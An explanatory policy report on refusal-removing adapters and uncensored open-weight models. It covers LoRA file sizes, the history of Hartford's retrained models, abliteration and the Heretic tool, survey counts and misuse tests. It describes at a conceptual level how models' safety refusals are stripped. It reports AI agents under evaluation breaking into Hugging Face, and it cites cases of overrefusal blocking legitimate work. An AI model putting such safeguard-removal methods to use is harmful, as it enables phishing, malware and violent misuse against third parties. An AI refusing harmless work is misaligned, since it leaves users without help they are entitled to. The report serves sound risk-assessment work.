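# Refusal-removing adapters for open language models: how far they transfer and whether they add risk

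## Adapters, refusals and open models

A refusal-removing adapter is a small file of numbers that makes an openly available language model decline fewer requests. For example, a model that normally refuses to write a phishing message will often write one when the adapter is loaded with it. People publish these adapters on model hubs, the websites where developers share models, alongside ordinary adapters that give a model a writing style or a specialist vocabulary.

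When someone publishes a small file that makes a popular open model stop refusing, a hub, hosting company or ministry judging the release has to work out what has changed. The model itself is the same as before. Thousands of people may already have a copy of it, and others may have long since published complete versions without refusals. But the file's size makes it easy to copy, and it may work for anybody who has the model. How much each of these facts should count depends on what a refusal is, where it is located, and what the file contains.

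### Open weights

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to turn input text into output text. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or OpenAI's gpt-oss, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Journalists often call such models "open source", but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, most developers publish the weights but not the training code and data. The difference hardly matters here, because the weights alone are enough to alter a model.

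The case for publishing model weights is strong. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and open weights let people without that money adapt one to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes on their own machines, without sending sensitive data to a third party. But nobody can take a release back. A hub can delete its copy, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but a motivated person will find the model elsewhere or already have it on a disk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that once the models are out, determined attackers could fine-tune them to get past refusals, and the company could neither add further protections nor revoke access.

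### Where a refusal sits

Developers build a chat model in stages. They first pretrain it to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words. The resulting pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Instruction tuning then trains it to respond to requests. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and further training adjusts the weights to make highly rated outputs more likely.

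Models also learn to refuse during this later training. Developers include requests they want the model to decline and reward it for declining. To teach gpt-oss to refuse requests for a wide range of content, such as illicit advice, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason over written safety rules before it answers.

A refusal is a trained response like any other. The same weights that produce a recipe also produce a refusal, and the model contains no list of banned words or separate refusal module. Anyone who downloads the weights can modify them, and so change how the model refuses.

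A company that runs a model for its customers can also use separate programs, called filters, to inspect each request and answer. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which compares moderation across chat services, distinguishes error refusals, where the service returns an error instead of an answer; canned refusals, where it returns a fixed message that a person wrote in advance; and generated refusals, which the model composes itself. Every model in the comparison generated refusals, but only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors, which were far more common in Gemini's own web interface. Errors and canned messages suggest filters outside the model, and these filters stay on the company's servers when someone downloads the weights. OpenAI therefore warns developers who use gpt-oss that they may have to add safeguards to match those in its own products.

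*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security firm 10a Labs, defines uncensoring as removing the refusal behaviour in a model's weights, as opposed to external filters or classifiers. Uncensoring also differs from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks an unaltered model with a cleverly worded prompt. According to *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a provider can patch its service against a jailbreak, whereas an altered model permanently complies with plain requests from anyone who runs it.

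A hosting service that screens outputs still does so after a customer loads a refusal-removing adapter, so the adapter removes only one of several safeguards. On a private laptop, the model's refusals are usually the only safeguard. An adapter that only removes refusals also does not give the model knowledge it never acquired. OpenAI filtered harmful material, particularly hazardous biology, out of gpt-oss's pretraining data. Someone would have to train the model on that material to add the missing knowledge, which is a different and larger job than removing refusals.

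### What an adapter holds

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a matrix W and passes the result on. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new examples) may change every entry of every matrix, so each fine-tuned variant is as large as the original model.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. They guessed that the change a model needs in order to learn a new task is much simpler than the model itself, and that two thin matrices could express it:

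W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added entry by entry. (Hu and colleagues also multiply BA by a constant, which one can fold into B.) When the model runs, A maps the k incoming numbers to r numbers, B maps those to d numbers, and the layer adds this correction to W's output. The correction can change the layer's output in at most r independent directions, however large W is. Training changes only A and B.

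A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-16 update to it needs 16 × 4096 numbers for each of B and A, or 131,072 in total, which is 0.8% of the original. In general, the count is the rank times the sum of the numbers of inputs and outputs, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out. For a d by d matrix and an update of rank r, the share is therefore 2r/d, which falls as models get wider and rises in proportion to the rank.

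Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained rank-16 adapters for Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, as part of *Heirloom*, a system for carrying personal settings from one phone model to the next. Each adapter covers every projection matrix in the model and has 17.4 million parameters, about 1% of the base. At 16-bit precision, or two bytes per parameter, the file is 35 MB. The saving can be much larger. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on only some of the matrices and cut the file for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred variants would then take 354 GB instead of 35 TB, because they all share one base model.

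Because one base model can serve many adapters, they are widely used, and most give no reason for suspicion. Phone makers, for example, load them onto the model that ships with the operating system. The size and shape of an adapter file don't reveal its purpose. An adapter that tags films and one that removes refusals can have identical dimensions and differ only in their numbers. Neither can generate anything without its base model, and Apple's documentation, which Chen and colleagues cite, describes its adapters as specific to one version of the model.

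People can weaken a model's refusals by training it further, or by editing the weights directly to suppress the internal signal associated with refusal. Either kind of change can be stored as an adapter. The training can be cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to advanced models, cites work in which researchers used LoRA to undo the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200 of computing.

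According to the same literature review, fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. Some adapters therefore reduce refusals unintentionally, and anyone who screens uploads by testing behaviour alone will not be able to distinguish these from adapters made for that purpose.

### Three ways to publish the same change

An adapter that removes a model's refusals can be distributed in three forms. Its maker can publish the adapter alone, for users to load alongside the base model. The maker can also merge it into the base model by computing W + BA once for every matrix and saving the result as a full checkpoint, a complete set of weights that needs no other file. The maker or, more likely, somebody else can then quantize the merged checkpoint so that it runs on modest hardware. The comparison below is for a model the size of Qwen3-1.7B, with checkpoint sizes calculated from the parameter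 count.

| Form | What the file holds | Approximate size | Needs the base model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapter | B and A for each adapted matrix | 35 MB | Yes |
| Merged full checkpoint, 16-bit | Every weight, with the change added in | 3.4 GB | No |
| Quantized copy of the merged checkpoint, 4-bit | Every weight, rounded | 0.9 GB | No |

Quantization means storing each weight in fewer bits. A model with 8 billion parameters, the most common size among the uncensored models that Sokhansanj counted, takes about 32 GB at 32 bits per weight, 16 GB at 16 bits, and by the same arithmetic about 4 GB at 4 bits. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so quantization rounds each weight to the nearest available value and stores a scale factor for each block of weights. The resulting copy is slightly imprecise but usually good enough for practical use. Some developers quantize their models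 before release. OpenAI stores most of gpt-oss at 4.25 bits per weight, which lets the 117-billion-parameter version fit on a single 80 GB graphics card and the 21-billion-parameter version run in 16 GB of memory.

A base model with an adapter computes the same thing as the merged checkpoint, apart from tiny rounding differences. Hu and colleagues designed LoRA so that a user can merge an adapter to avoid any loss of speed, then subtract BA to recover the original. A reviewer therefore has no reason to object to one form and approve the other on the ground that an adapter "isn't a model". The forms do differ in who can use them and in what a takedown achieves. Using the adapter requires the right base model and software that can combine the two, while the quantized copy runs on a reasonably good laptop.

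### Why people want models that refuse less

Many refusals are mistakes. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) studies overrefusal, where a model declines a harmless request because of a single word in it. In the small open-weight models studied, changing the wording of harmful prompts also made refusals less common and the responses modestly more harmful. Some apparent caution is a reaction to vocabulary, which blocks people with legitimate requests, such as novelists and nurses, about as readily as it blocks criminals.

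Other refusals are intentional but have little to do with safety. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for listing the topics a model will not discuss and applies it to Llama-3.3-70B and a DeepSeek variant of that model. The lists differed substantially, and the DeepSeek variant showed patterns consistent with political censorship in line with the Chinese Communist Party. Removing those refusals is hard to call a loss of safety. Eric Hartford, who develops a widely used family of uncensored models, argues more broadly that because he owns his computer, the software on it should do what he asks. He also argues that developers who want to build their own rules into a model need to start from one without somebody else's.

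The most concrete recent case of refusals obstructing legitimate work comes from security. In July 2026, autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main model hub. OpenAI later identified the agents as its own models under evaluation. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events full of real attack commands. They first tried commercial models, whose safety guardrails blocked the requests. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that in the middle of an incident "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". He has a commercial interest in the question, since his company's business is hosting open models. The responders finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an ordinary open-weight model that nobody had uncensored, so the case does not show that such work requires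 removing a model's refusals. Hugging Face also wrote that the episode was no argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Researchers also use altered models, because a developer has to alter and test a model to learn the worst that people could do with it. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned it for biology, chemistry and hacking, and concluded that even the altered versions stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability. It did not release those versions. Research of this kind requires such models to exist, but that doesn't mean they have to be on a public hub.

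Public code shows some of what people build with uncensored models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that integrate, recommend or default to one. General chatbots made up 37%, security tools 16% and document processing another 16%, while 92 projects were for adult role-play or storytelling. The firm classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, a label that covers hacking, fraud and malware but also content that specifically exploits the missing guardrails. It called the rest ambiguous. An AI classifier assigned these labels in a single pass, and no human checked them. The counts also give a repository with no users the same weight as a popular one. The 25% figure is therefore rough, though only a very large error would make the true share negligible.

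Test results also support the worry about misuse. When Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones, the modified models answered 80.0% in part or in full, while the unmodified models answered 19.2%. For requests for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, the rate rose from almost zero to more than 75%. An answer isn't necessarily useful help, but the refusals had clearly had an effect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because releases cross borders, nobody can recall them, and their safeguards are fairly easy to remove.

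The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and describes the concern as limited to highly motivated malicious actors. A ready-made adapter doesn't change users' incentives, but it removes most of the need for skill, as does any uncensored model already uploaded in full.

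## How uncensored models came to be shared, 2023 to 2026

Hobbyists, and later companies, have been sharing uncensored models since 2023, so a refusal-removing adapter published today adds to an existing supply. A reviewer needs some idea of that supply to judge what another adapter changes. At each stage of this short history, making an uncensored model took less skill than before.

### 2023: filtered training data

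Hartford argued for uncensored models in an essay about four he had released: three sizes of WizardLM and one version of Wizard-Vicuna. The essay was circulating by 3 July 2023, when *The "threat" of unmoderated chatbots* (2023), on the conservative commentary site Hot Air, quoted a line from it.

Developers trained the original versions of these models on questions and answers generated with ChatGPT, so the models also learned to refuse requests that ChatGPT had refused. Some of these refusals were silly. In one WizardLM training example, the user pretends to be a spy and asks for help with a harmless word puzzle, hiding a short message in a list of quotes about success. The recorded answer declines to assist with espionage. Hartford deleted as many refusals as he could find, along with answers he considered biased, and repeated the original training on the rest. He wasn't the first to try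 this, and he adapted a script that others had written for Vicuna. Training the smallest model took about a day on rented data-centre hardware.

Hartford thought OpenAI's safety training was good for general purposes, and he agreed that a public chatbot should resist explaining how to build bombs. He objected to one company's rules spreading, through ChatGPT's output, into open models all over the world. He thought those rules reflected American popular culture, American law and a liberal political outlook. He wrote that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserved their own model, and that there was no "one true correct alignment". He called his alternative, in which people add the values they choose, "composable alignment".

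One reader replied under the essay that refusals are easy to spot, but that nobody can pick out "biased" answers without applying a bias of their own. That seems right, and some later developers are open about the values they train in. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors* reported that the Texas company Nous Research retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B in November 2026 "to reinforce Western values". By the company's own measurement, answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1%. The retraining replaced one government's preferences with other values, which isn't neutral but is close to what Hartford had asked for.

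Other critics in 2023 worried more about harm than bias. The New York Times reported on the new chatbots that July, and according to a summary by the First Amendment Coalition, people feared child sexual abuse material, hate and lies. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology, warned that someone could easily retrain an uncensored chatbot to push a particular story in endless variations.

Hartford found his human opponents shrill, so he asked GPT-4 to argue against him instead. He published the result in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, along with a counter-argument also written by GPT-4. Two of the rebuttal's five points bear directly on his essay. One is that if every interest group deserves its own model, so does a violent extremist group. The other is that his comparison of a model with a toaster, which simply does what its owner wants, leaves out the effects on everybody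 else. The counter-argument is that the law should punish misuse and leave the tool alone. Hartford declared his own side "stronger and, of course, correct", but he never explained which groups, if any, should go without a model.

Models labeled "uncensored" varied in how readily they answered harmful requests. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* describes asking several chatbots for a plan to round up all the Jews in the United States. ChatGPT refused, while Hartford's smallest WizardLM model offered suggestions. A model from Dolphin, his later family, first explained why the question was a bad one and produced ideas only when the reporter pressed it. A single prompt is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the method used, since deleting refusals from a dataset doesn't remove all reluctance from a model trained on the rest.

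Dolphin became the most widely used of these families. In the 10a Labs survey, 30% of the GitHub applications run on a Dolphin model. The firm attributes this mainly to convenience, because Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, offers Dolphin in its standard catalogue. Venice.ai, which sells access to many models, later commissioned its own edition of Dolphin from Hartford.

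### 2024: one direction

Filtering a dataset and retraining a model on it takes time, hardware and the dataset itself. A 2024 paper by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, made a quicker method possible. It found that whether a chat model refuses depends largely on one pattern, or "direction", in the numbers the model computes internally.

A developer using the name FailSpy then published a technique, abliteration, that edits a model's weights to suppress that signal. This account comes from *What is abliteration*, documentation by Abliteration.ai, a company that sells access to such models. FailSpy first applied the technique to Llama 3, and others extended it to Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and other models. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, explains that the word combines "ablation"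 and "obliteration". In machine learning, ablation means removing part of a system to learn what that part did.

Abliteration.ai, which has a product to sell, calls the edit minimal and surgical. But according to *Guardrails Under Test*, abliterated models can perform measurably worse than the originals and behave quite differently, and the outcome is uncertain for the largest models. Still, the technique mainly required someone who understood the internals of a language model, and it needed no filtered dataset or training run.

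Abliterated checkpoints also gave people a second source of refusal-removing adapters. Until then, anyone who wanted one had to train it. An abliterated checkpoint already contains the change, so a developer can derive an adapter from it instead. It is hard to say when the first adapters derived this way appeared or how many exist. 10a Labs lists LoRA adapters among the ways people remove refusals, but it sorts its finds into original models, compressed copies, merges of several models, and datasets, with no separate category for adapters. The ecosystem figures below therefore describe uncensored releases in general and are not counts of adapters.

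### Late 2025: Heretic

In November 2025 the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's tool Heretic, which automates abliteration, began to show up in public releases. Its user no longer had to understand the inside of a model. The 10a Labs data, which cover Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, show how quickly people took it up. The firm found no model made with Heretic in October 2025. In November it found 132, or 55.5% of that month's new original uncensored models. ("Original" here means that somebody removed the refusals, as opposed to repackaging a model that already lacked them.)

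People published about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The cumulative number of producers, the accounts that make originals, rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. That works out to about 29 new producers a month before Heretic and about 92 a month afterwards.

Heretic probably doesn't account for all of this growth. It produced 54% of new originals in the first quarter of 2026. If that share held for the whole period, other methods produced around 155 models a month, well above the old average of 89, though that average covers nearly two years and doesn't show any growth within them. But some of these other models may also have been made with Heretic, since 21% of all originals have no technique listed and another 17% are abliterated models with no tool named. The counts also come from the same unchecked AI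 classifier as the firm's application figures. A few misclassified models couldn't explain a near-fourfold rise, but the exact multiple is unreliable.

Heretic's users also published more models each, averaging 4.6, compared with 2.1 for people who retrained models on filtered data. About 49% of Heretic's users stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used retraining methods. One account altered models from 72 families in 79 days. Someone like that can process each new release as it comes out, without a particular reason for choosing it, so any popular open-weight model will probably soon have an uncensored version.

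Chinese models were the basis for 1% of new uncensored models in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Most of these Chinese models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. 10a Labs attributes the shift to Qwen's popularity as an open model and found no sign of a preference for Chinese models as such. Producers also favour small models, and 41% of the entries have 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer.

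### 2026: the press and Congress take notice

Until 2026, mostly researchers and hobbyists followed uncensored models. In late April, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models by the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a university consortium supported by the Department of Homeland Security. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that he had found it frightening how readily available the software was "on kind of the black market". NPR described the event in May in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* and pointed out that Hugging Face and GitHub are not black markets. The distinction matters for policy because the models were on ordinary public websites with identifiable owners, terms of service and moderators.

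Also in May, the Financial Times reported its own test of Heretic, in an article that The Irish Times republished as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Its reporters used the tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original refused. The newspaper and Alice, an AI security company, also tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3, which wrote code to steal credit card details and stories describing child sexual abuse. The reporters don't say what computer they used, which matters because Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters and takes about 140 GB at 16 bits, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. They also don't report checking whether the answers were correct or useful. Still, they did in minutes what had taken Hartford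 a day of training on a much smaller model.

Google replied that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models". Meta declined to comment. GitHub said it bans content that directly supports active attacks but allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps security researchers.

Weidmann claimed to the newspaper that people had made more than 3,500 models with Heretic and downloaded such models 13 million times. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the 10a Labs data, which suggest about 800 Heretic originals by early March. He may have been counting repackaged copies or models that the firm's keyword searches missed, and production may have jumped in the spring. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, because one person or automated script can download the same model many times. Weidmann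 also said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, which is plausible given what the reporters managed.

His reasons resemble Hartford's. He told NPR that AI models are tools, like search engines, and that a very small group of companies currently decides what is acceptable. He argued that letting only the powerful have unrestricted models would "lock in power structures forever". He was also working to keep his tool available outside the hubs, in case they took abliterated models down.

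NPR reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. According to NCITE's research, they now outnumber models uncensored by other methods. Much less is known about how people use them, because the models run on private machines. NPR found scattered cases: accounts on X that described making pornography, a user of a cybercrime forum who recommended Heretic to a would-be phone scammer, and someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. These are people's own statements online, and they don't show how common such uses are.

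### Since the summer

In July, more than 70 companies that develop or use open-weight models, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The signatories acknowledged that open models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

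In September, Abliteration.ai launched a paid service that lets customers use altered models, including a version of GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, through a browser or from their own software. Customers of such a service don't need to download a model or have the hardware to run it. The company's co-founder said that defenders have to imitate attackers to keep up with them, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared the models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them for harm. The company offered customers an optional moderation layer but had not yet introduced robust identity checks. An earlier business, Venice.ai, was already selling uncensored models, priced by the amount of text processed, when 10a Labs carried out its survey.

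GLM-5.3 shows why the largest open models now worry people more than the small ones hobbyists prefer. On 29 September Anthropic published an evaluation of the model's hacking ability. GLM-5.3 built complete working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on one benchmark, against 56 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic also abliterated the model. *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, from the Japanese outlet ITmedia, reported that this took about 2,200 GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) and cost about $4,400 in computing. Refusals fell to about 3% and 2% on two standard sets of harmful requests, and to 12% on a third. The altered model did as well as the original on science questions and lost only a few percent on some of the hacking tests.

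Anthropic competes with Zhipu and does not release its own weights, so it has an interest in the conclusion. If its figures are right, though, "ten minutes" is misleading as a general description, because removing the refusals from one of the most capable open models cost thousands of dollars. That is too much for a curious teenager but very little for a criminal group, and only one person has to pay it if that person then uploads the result.

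The broadest test so far came in October from Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit. It tested 134 models with 627 requests that a terrorist might make, and all 13 of the abliterated models failed, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). The National reported that all but two of the 134 models gave useful information, whereas CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five failed. The CBS figure counts the 81 models that gave at least one complete answer, while The National's also includes another 51 that gave some useful advice.

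The comparison within a single model is more informative. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 on the group's safety scale, and its abliterated version scored about 3. The drop shows that abliteration greatly reduced refusals, but it is weaker evidence of danger. As CBS News reported, the benchmark measures only whether a model supplies the requested information, which a person might still be unable to use. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the group found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models.

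Tech Against Terrorism also found that abliterated versions of popular open models appear online less than three days after release, and within a day for one Alibaba model. So if a refusal-removing adapter is for a well-known model that is more than a week old, a full uncensored version of that model probably already exists. This may not hold for obscure models, or for models so large that few people can afford to alter them.

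The group counted more than 29,000 repositories (project pages on a hub, with their files) that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. This is far more than the earlier numbers, but the counts cover different things, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of growth.

| Who counted | Period or date | What the figure covers | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
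| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | All repositories linked to removing safeguards, including compressed copies, merges and datasets | 12,360 |
| Weidmann (his claim) | May 2026 | Models made with Heretic | over 3,500 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | over 6,000 |
| Tech Against Terrorism | Late September 2026 | Repositories advertising a model as uncensored or without safeguards | over 29,000 |

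The two most comparable counts are 12,360 and 29,000, since both include repackaged copies. But 10a Labs discarded nearly a third of its search results as false positives, while Tech Against Terrorism counted what uploaders advertised. The supply has clearly grown, but these counts don't show by how much.

Tech Against Terrorism wants hubs to hide altered models from search results if they fail an independent test. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning and society, welcomed the benchmark but called some of the group's recommendations incompatible with open research. He said that "abliterated" does not mean "harmful", and cited his company's trouble with refusals during the July break-in. Hugging Face does remove some models. It took down a modified GLM-5.3 for breaking its content policy, according to Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late*, citing a security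 publication. By November, bloggers were urging people to save copies of open models. They said they were worried about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, but saved copies would also survive a later takedown.

Also in November, a security researcher who had scanned more than three million Hugging Face repositories reported finding malware in five "uncensored" models, according to HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a repost of a report by the Japanese site Gigazine. Some of the malware stole saved browser passwords and could record keystrokes. In at least one case, the uploader published a model that did nothing harmful at first, then activated the malware with an update about two weeks later, so a check at upload could have missed it.

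## In what form uncensored models reach their users

Most of the uncensored models on Hugging Face are quantized copies that run on an ordinary computer. Full checkpoints are fewer, though they may account for most of the downloads. Nobody appears to have published a count of refusal-removing adapters, so their share of the total is unknown.

### Three counts of the supply

The most recent count comes from the 10a Labs survey, which ends in early March 2026. The firm searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them in Chinese or Japanese, and checked everything published by 15 prolific accounts, finding 17,727 repositories. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort each one as an original uncensored model, a compressed redistribution (a repackaged copy, usually quantized), a merge of several models, a dataset or a false positive. After removing the false positives, the firm counted 3,471 originals,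 8,164 compressed redistributions, 547 merges and 178 datasets.

That is about 2.4 compressed copies per original, but some originals have far more than others. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. The remaining originals average fewer than two. The firm calculated the overall average by dividing total copies by total originals, so many originals may have no copies.

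The firm found at least 1,011 redistributors, but three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged copies. One takes requests from the public. Another, which has since disappeared from Hugging Face, selected models with uncensoring-related words in their names or descriptions. The third has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds and describes itself as part of the team that takes requests, so the supply may depend on even fewer people than these figures indicate. Only 24% of producers also redistribute. The rest can leave repackaging to others, who can convert an uploaded full checkpoint without asking the uploader.

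*Uncensored AI in the Wild* covers an earlier period, up to 9 September 2025. Sokhansanj searched model names, tags and descriptions for words that suggest missing safeguards, and kept 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. At least 4,609 of the repositories (53.5%) contain files in GGUF, a format designed for consumer hardware. Software that reads GGUF can run models too large for a graphics card by keeping part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory, though this is slower. The most common repository size was 15.8 GB.

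Hugging Face had recorded 43.1 million downloads of these repositories, not much more than the 38.4 million that a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had at the time. The 20 most downloaded accounts received 85.8% of the downloads, and the top five received 60.6%.

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) mapped which models and datasets on Hugging Face derive from which others, labelled some of them by hand, and trained a program to infer, mainly from these relationships, which of the rest were uncensored. By July 2025 they had identified 11,598 uncensored models, about 75% of them compressed copies. Their definition is broader than the other two because it includes any model without safeguards, even a pretrained model that was never trained to refuse.

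| Study | Data up to | Repositories | Compressed or in GGUF | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | 8,647 (75%) | Not counted |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | 8,608 | 4,609 (54%) | Not counted |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | 8,164 (66%) | Not counted |

In all three studies, more than half of the uncensored models were versions made for modest hardware. The researchers searched the same website for similar words, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent samples would be.

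### What people download

A repository that nobody downloads counts as much in these totals as a popular one. Sokhansanj also looked at downloads and found that 47.5% of repositories indicate that they are quantized, but these received only 10.1% of tracked downloads. He concludes that the quantized copies represent "infrastructure rather than actual usage". He thinks they are downloaded less because developers want uncompressed models, since further changes work badly on quantized ones, and because a 16-bit model with 8 billion parameters just about fits on a high-end gaming card.

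That account of what developers want is plausible, but the 10.1% is probably too low. Sokhansanj inferred each model's precision from its name, tags and settings, and treated unlabeled models as full precision. His totals suggest that this method misclassified many GGUF repositories. He found more than 4,500 of them, but 47.5% of 8,608 is only about 4,090, so he must have counted at least 400 as unquantized. If the percentage refers to the 5,749 repositories left after he removed unclear cases, the number is closer to 1,800. GGUF files can hold unquantized weights, but people mostly use the format for quantized ones.

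The download totals are also hard to reconcile. GGUF repositories had 2.76 million downloads in this part of the analysis, but a single account had 9.2 million in the full dataset, and 10a Labs lists that account as the largest source of compressed copies. The repositories that Sokhansanj removed may explain some of the gap, but it is too wide to rely much on the 10.1% figure.

Download counts also favour full checkpoints for reasons mostly unrelated to what people run at home. Each new rented server may download the whole model again, and a redistributor has to download a full checkpoint to compress it. Hugging Face's figures also exclude copies that people get from Ollama's own catalogue. The safest reading is that full checkpoints lead in recorded downloads, and that more people run quantized copies than those downloads suggest, though how many is unknown.

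Some users never handle a model file. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that run on open uncensored models, many of them for erotic role-play. 10a Labs found 110 projects that mention Telegram, where people can talk to a model through a chat bot. The operator of such a service chooses whether to run an adapter or a full checkpoint, and the customer would have no reason to notice which.

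### Why the adapters are missing

Lin and colleagues come closest to counting these adapters. They found 1,620 models that people had made uncensored through training, 562 of which came with a description of the training method. In 523 of those 562 cases (93%), the developer had trained only a small number of parameters, mostly with LoRA or a variant of it that works on a quantized base model. LoRA is therefore the usual way to retrain a model for this purpose, at least among people who describe their method. Some developers may have merged their adapters into the base model before uploading, so it is unknown how many of the 523 can be downloaded as adapters.

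The other two studies did not count adapters separately. In the scheme used by 10a Labs, an adapter trained to remove refusals would count as an original uncensored model, like a full checkpoint. An adapter derived from somebody else's abliterated checkpoint doesn't fit any category well, because its maker neither removed the refusals nor compressed the model. Sokhansanj recorded whether a repository used GGUF and whether it contained a merge, but had no label for adapters. An adapter without a precision label would either have been left out of his download analysis or counted as a full-precision model.

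Hugging Face's model tree, which links models to the versions people have derived from them, is another place to look. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) used such trees to study 1.86 million models, but it focused on how traits such as licences and languages change from one generation to the next. The trees also have large gaps. According to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face have a listed parent, and more than half have no description. Even a complete tree would show only that a file is an adapter, not what the adapter does.

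A rough count looks feasible, because an adapter repository is usually easy to recognise from its list of files, and Sokhansanj collected these lists for the repositories he studied. Researchers could pick out the adapters among models advertised as uncensored, then test a sample of them. Until someone does this, any claim about how common such adapters are is a guess.

### How reliable the counts are

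All three studies depend heavily on keywords, which miss uncensored models with names that don't identify them and pick up irrelevant models. For example, Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", which also matches ordinary models for interactive fiction.

Lin and colleagues tested three ways of classifying models on a set whose status they had already established. Keyword matching classified 74% of them correctly, Llama 3.3 classified 85% correctly when given each model's description, and their own program reached 99%. 10a Labs used GPT-5, a stronger model than Llama 3.3, but did not measure its error rate. Even an error rate of 15% probably wouldn't change the finding that copies greatly outnumber originals, but it could easily affect smaller categories, such as the 547 merges. Classifying models from their descriptions may also get harder, because *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*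 found that descriptions become shorter and more standardized from parent model to derivative.

The download figures are also incomplete, because Hugging Face gave none for 837 of the repositories Sokhansanj studied. The journal published a two-page notice about his article, *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, in January 2026, which is worth checking before relying on an exact number from it.

Copies on other sites are a larger gap. Lin and colleagues looked for their 11,598 models on five other platforms and found 3,826 of them (33%), mostly on OpenCSG and ModelScope. Neither of the other studies covers those sites, and none of the three can count copies that people share privately. All the totals therefore omit some copies, although false positives inflate them.

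### Convenience appears to matter more than file size

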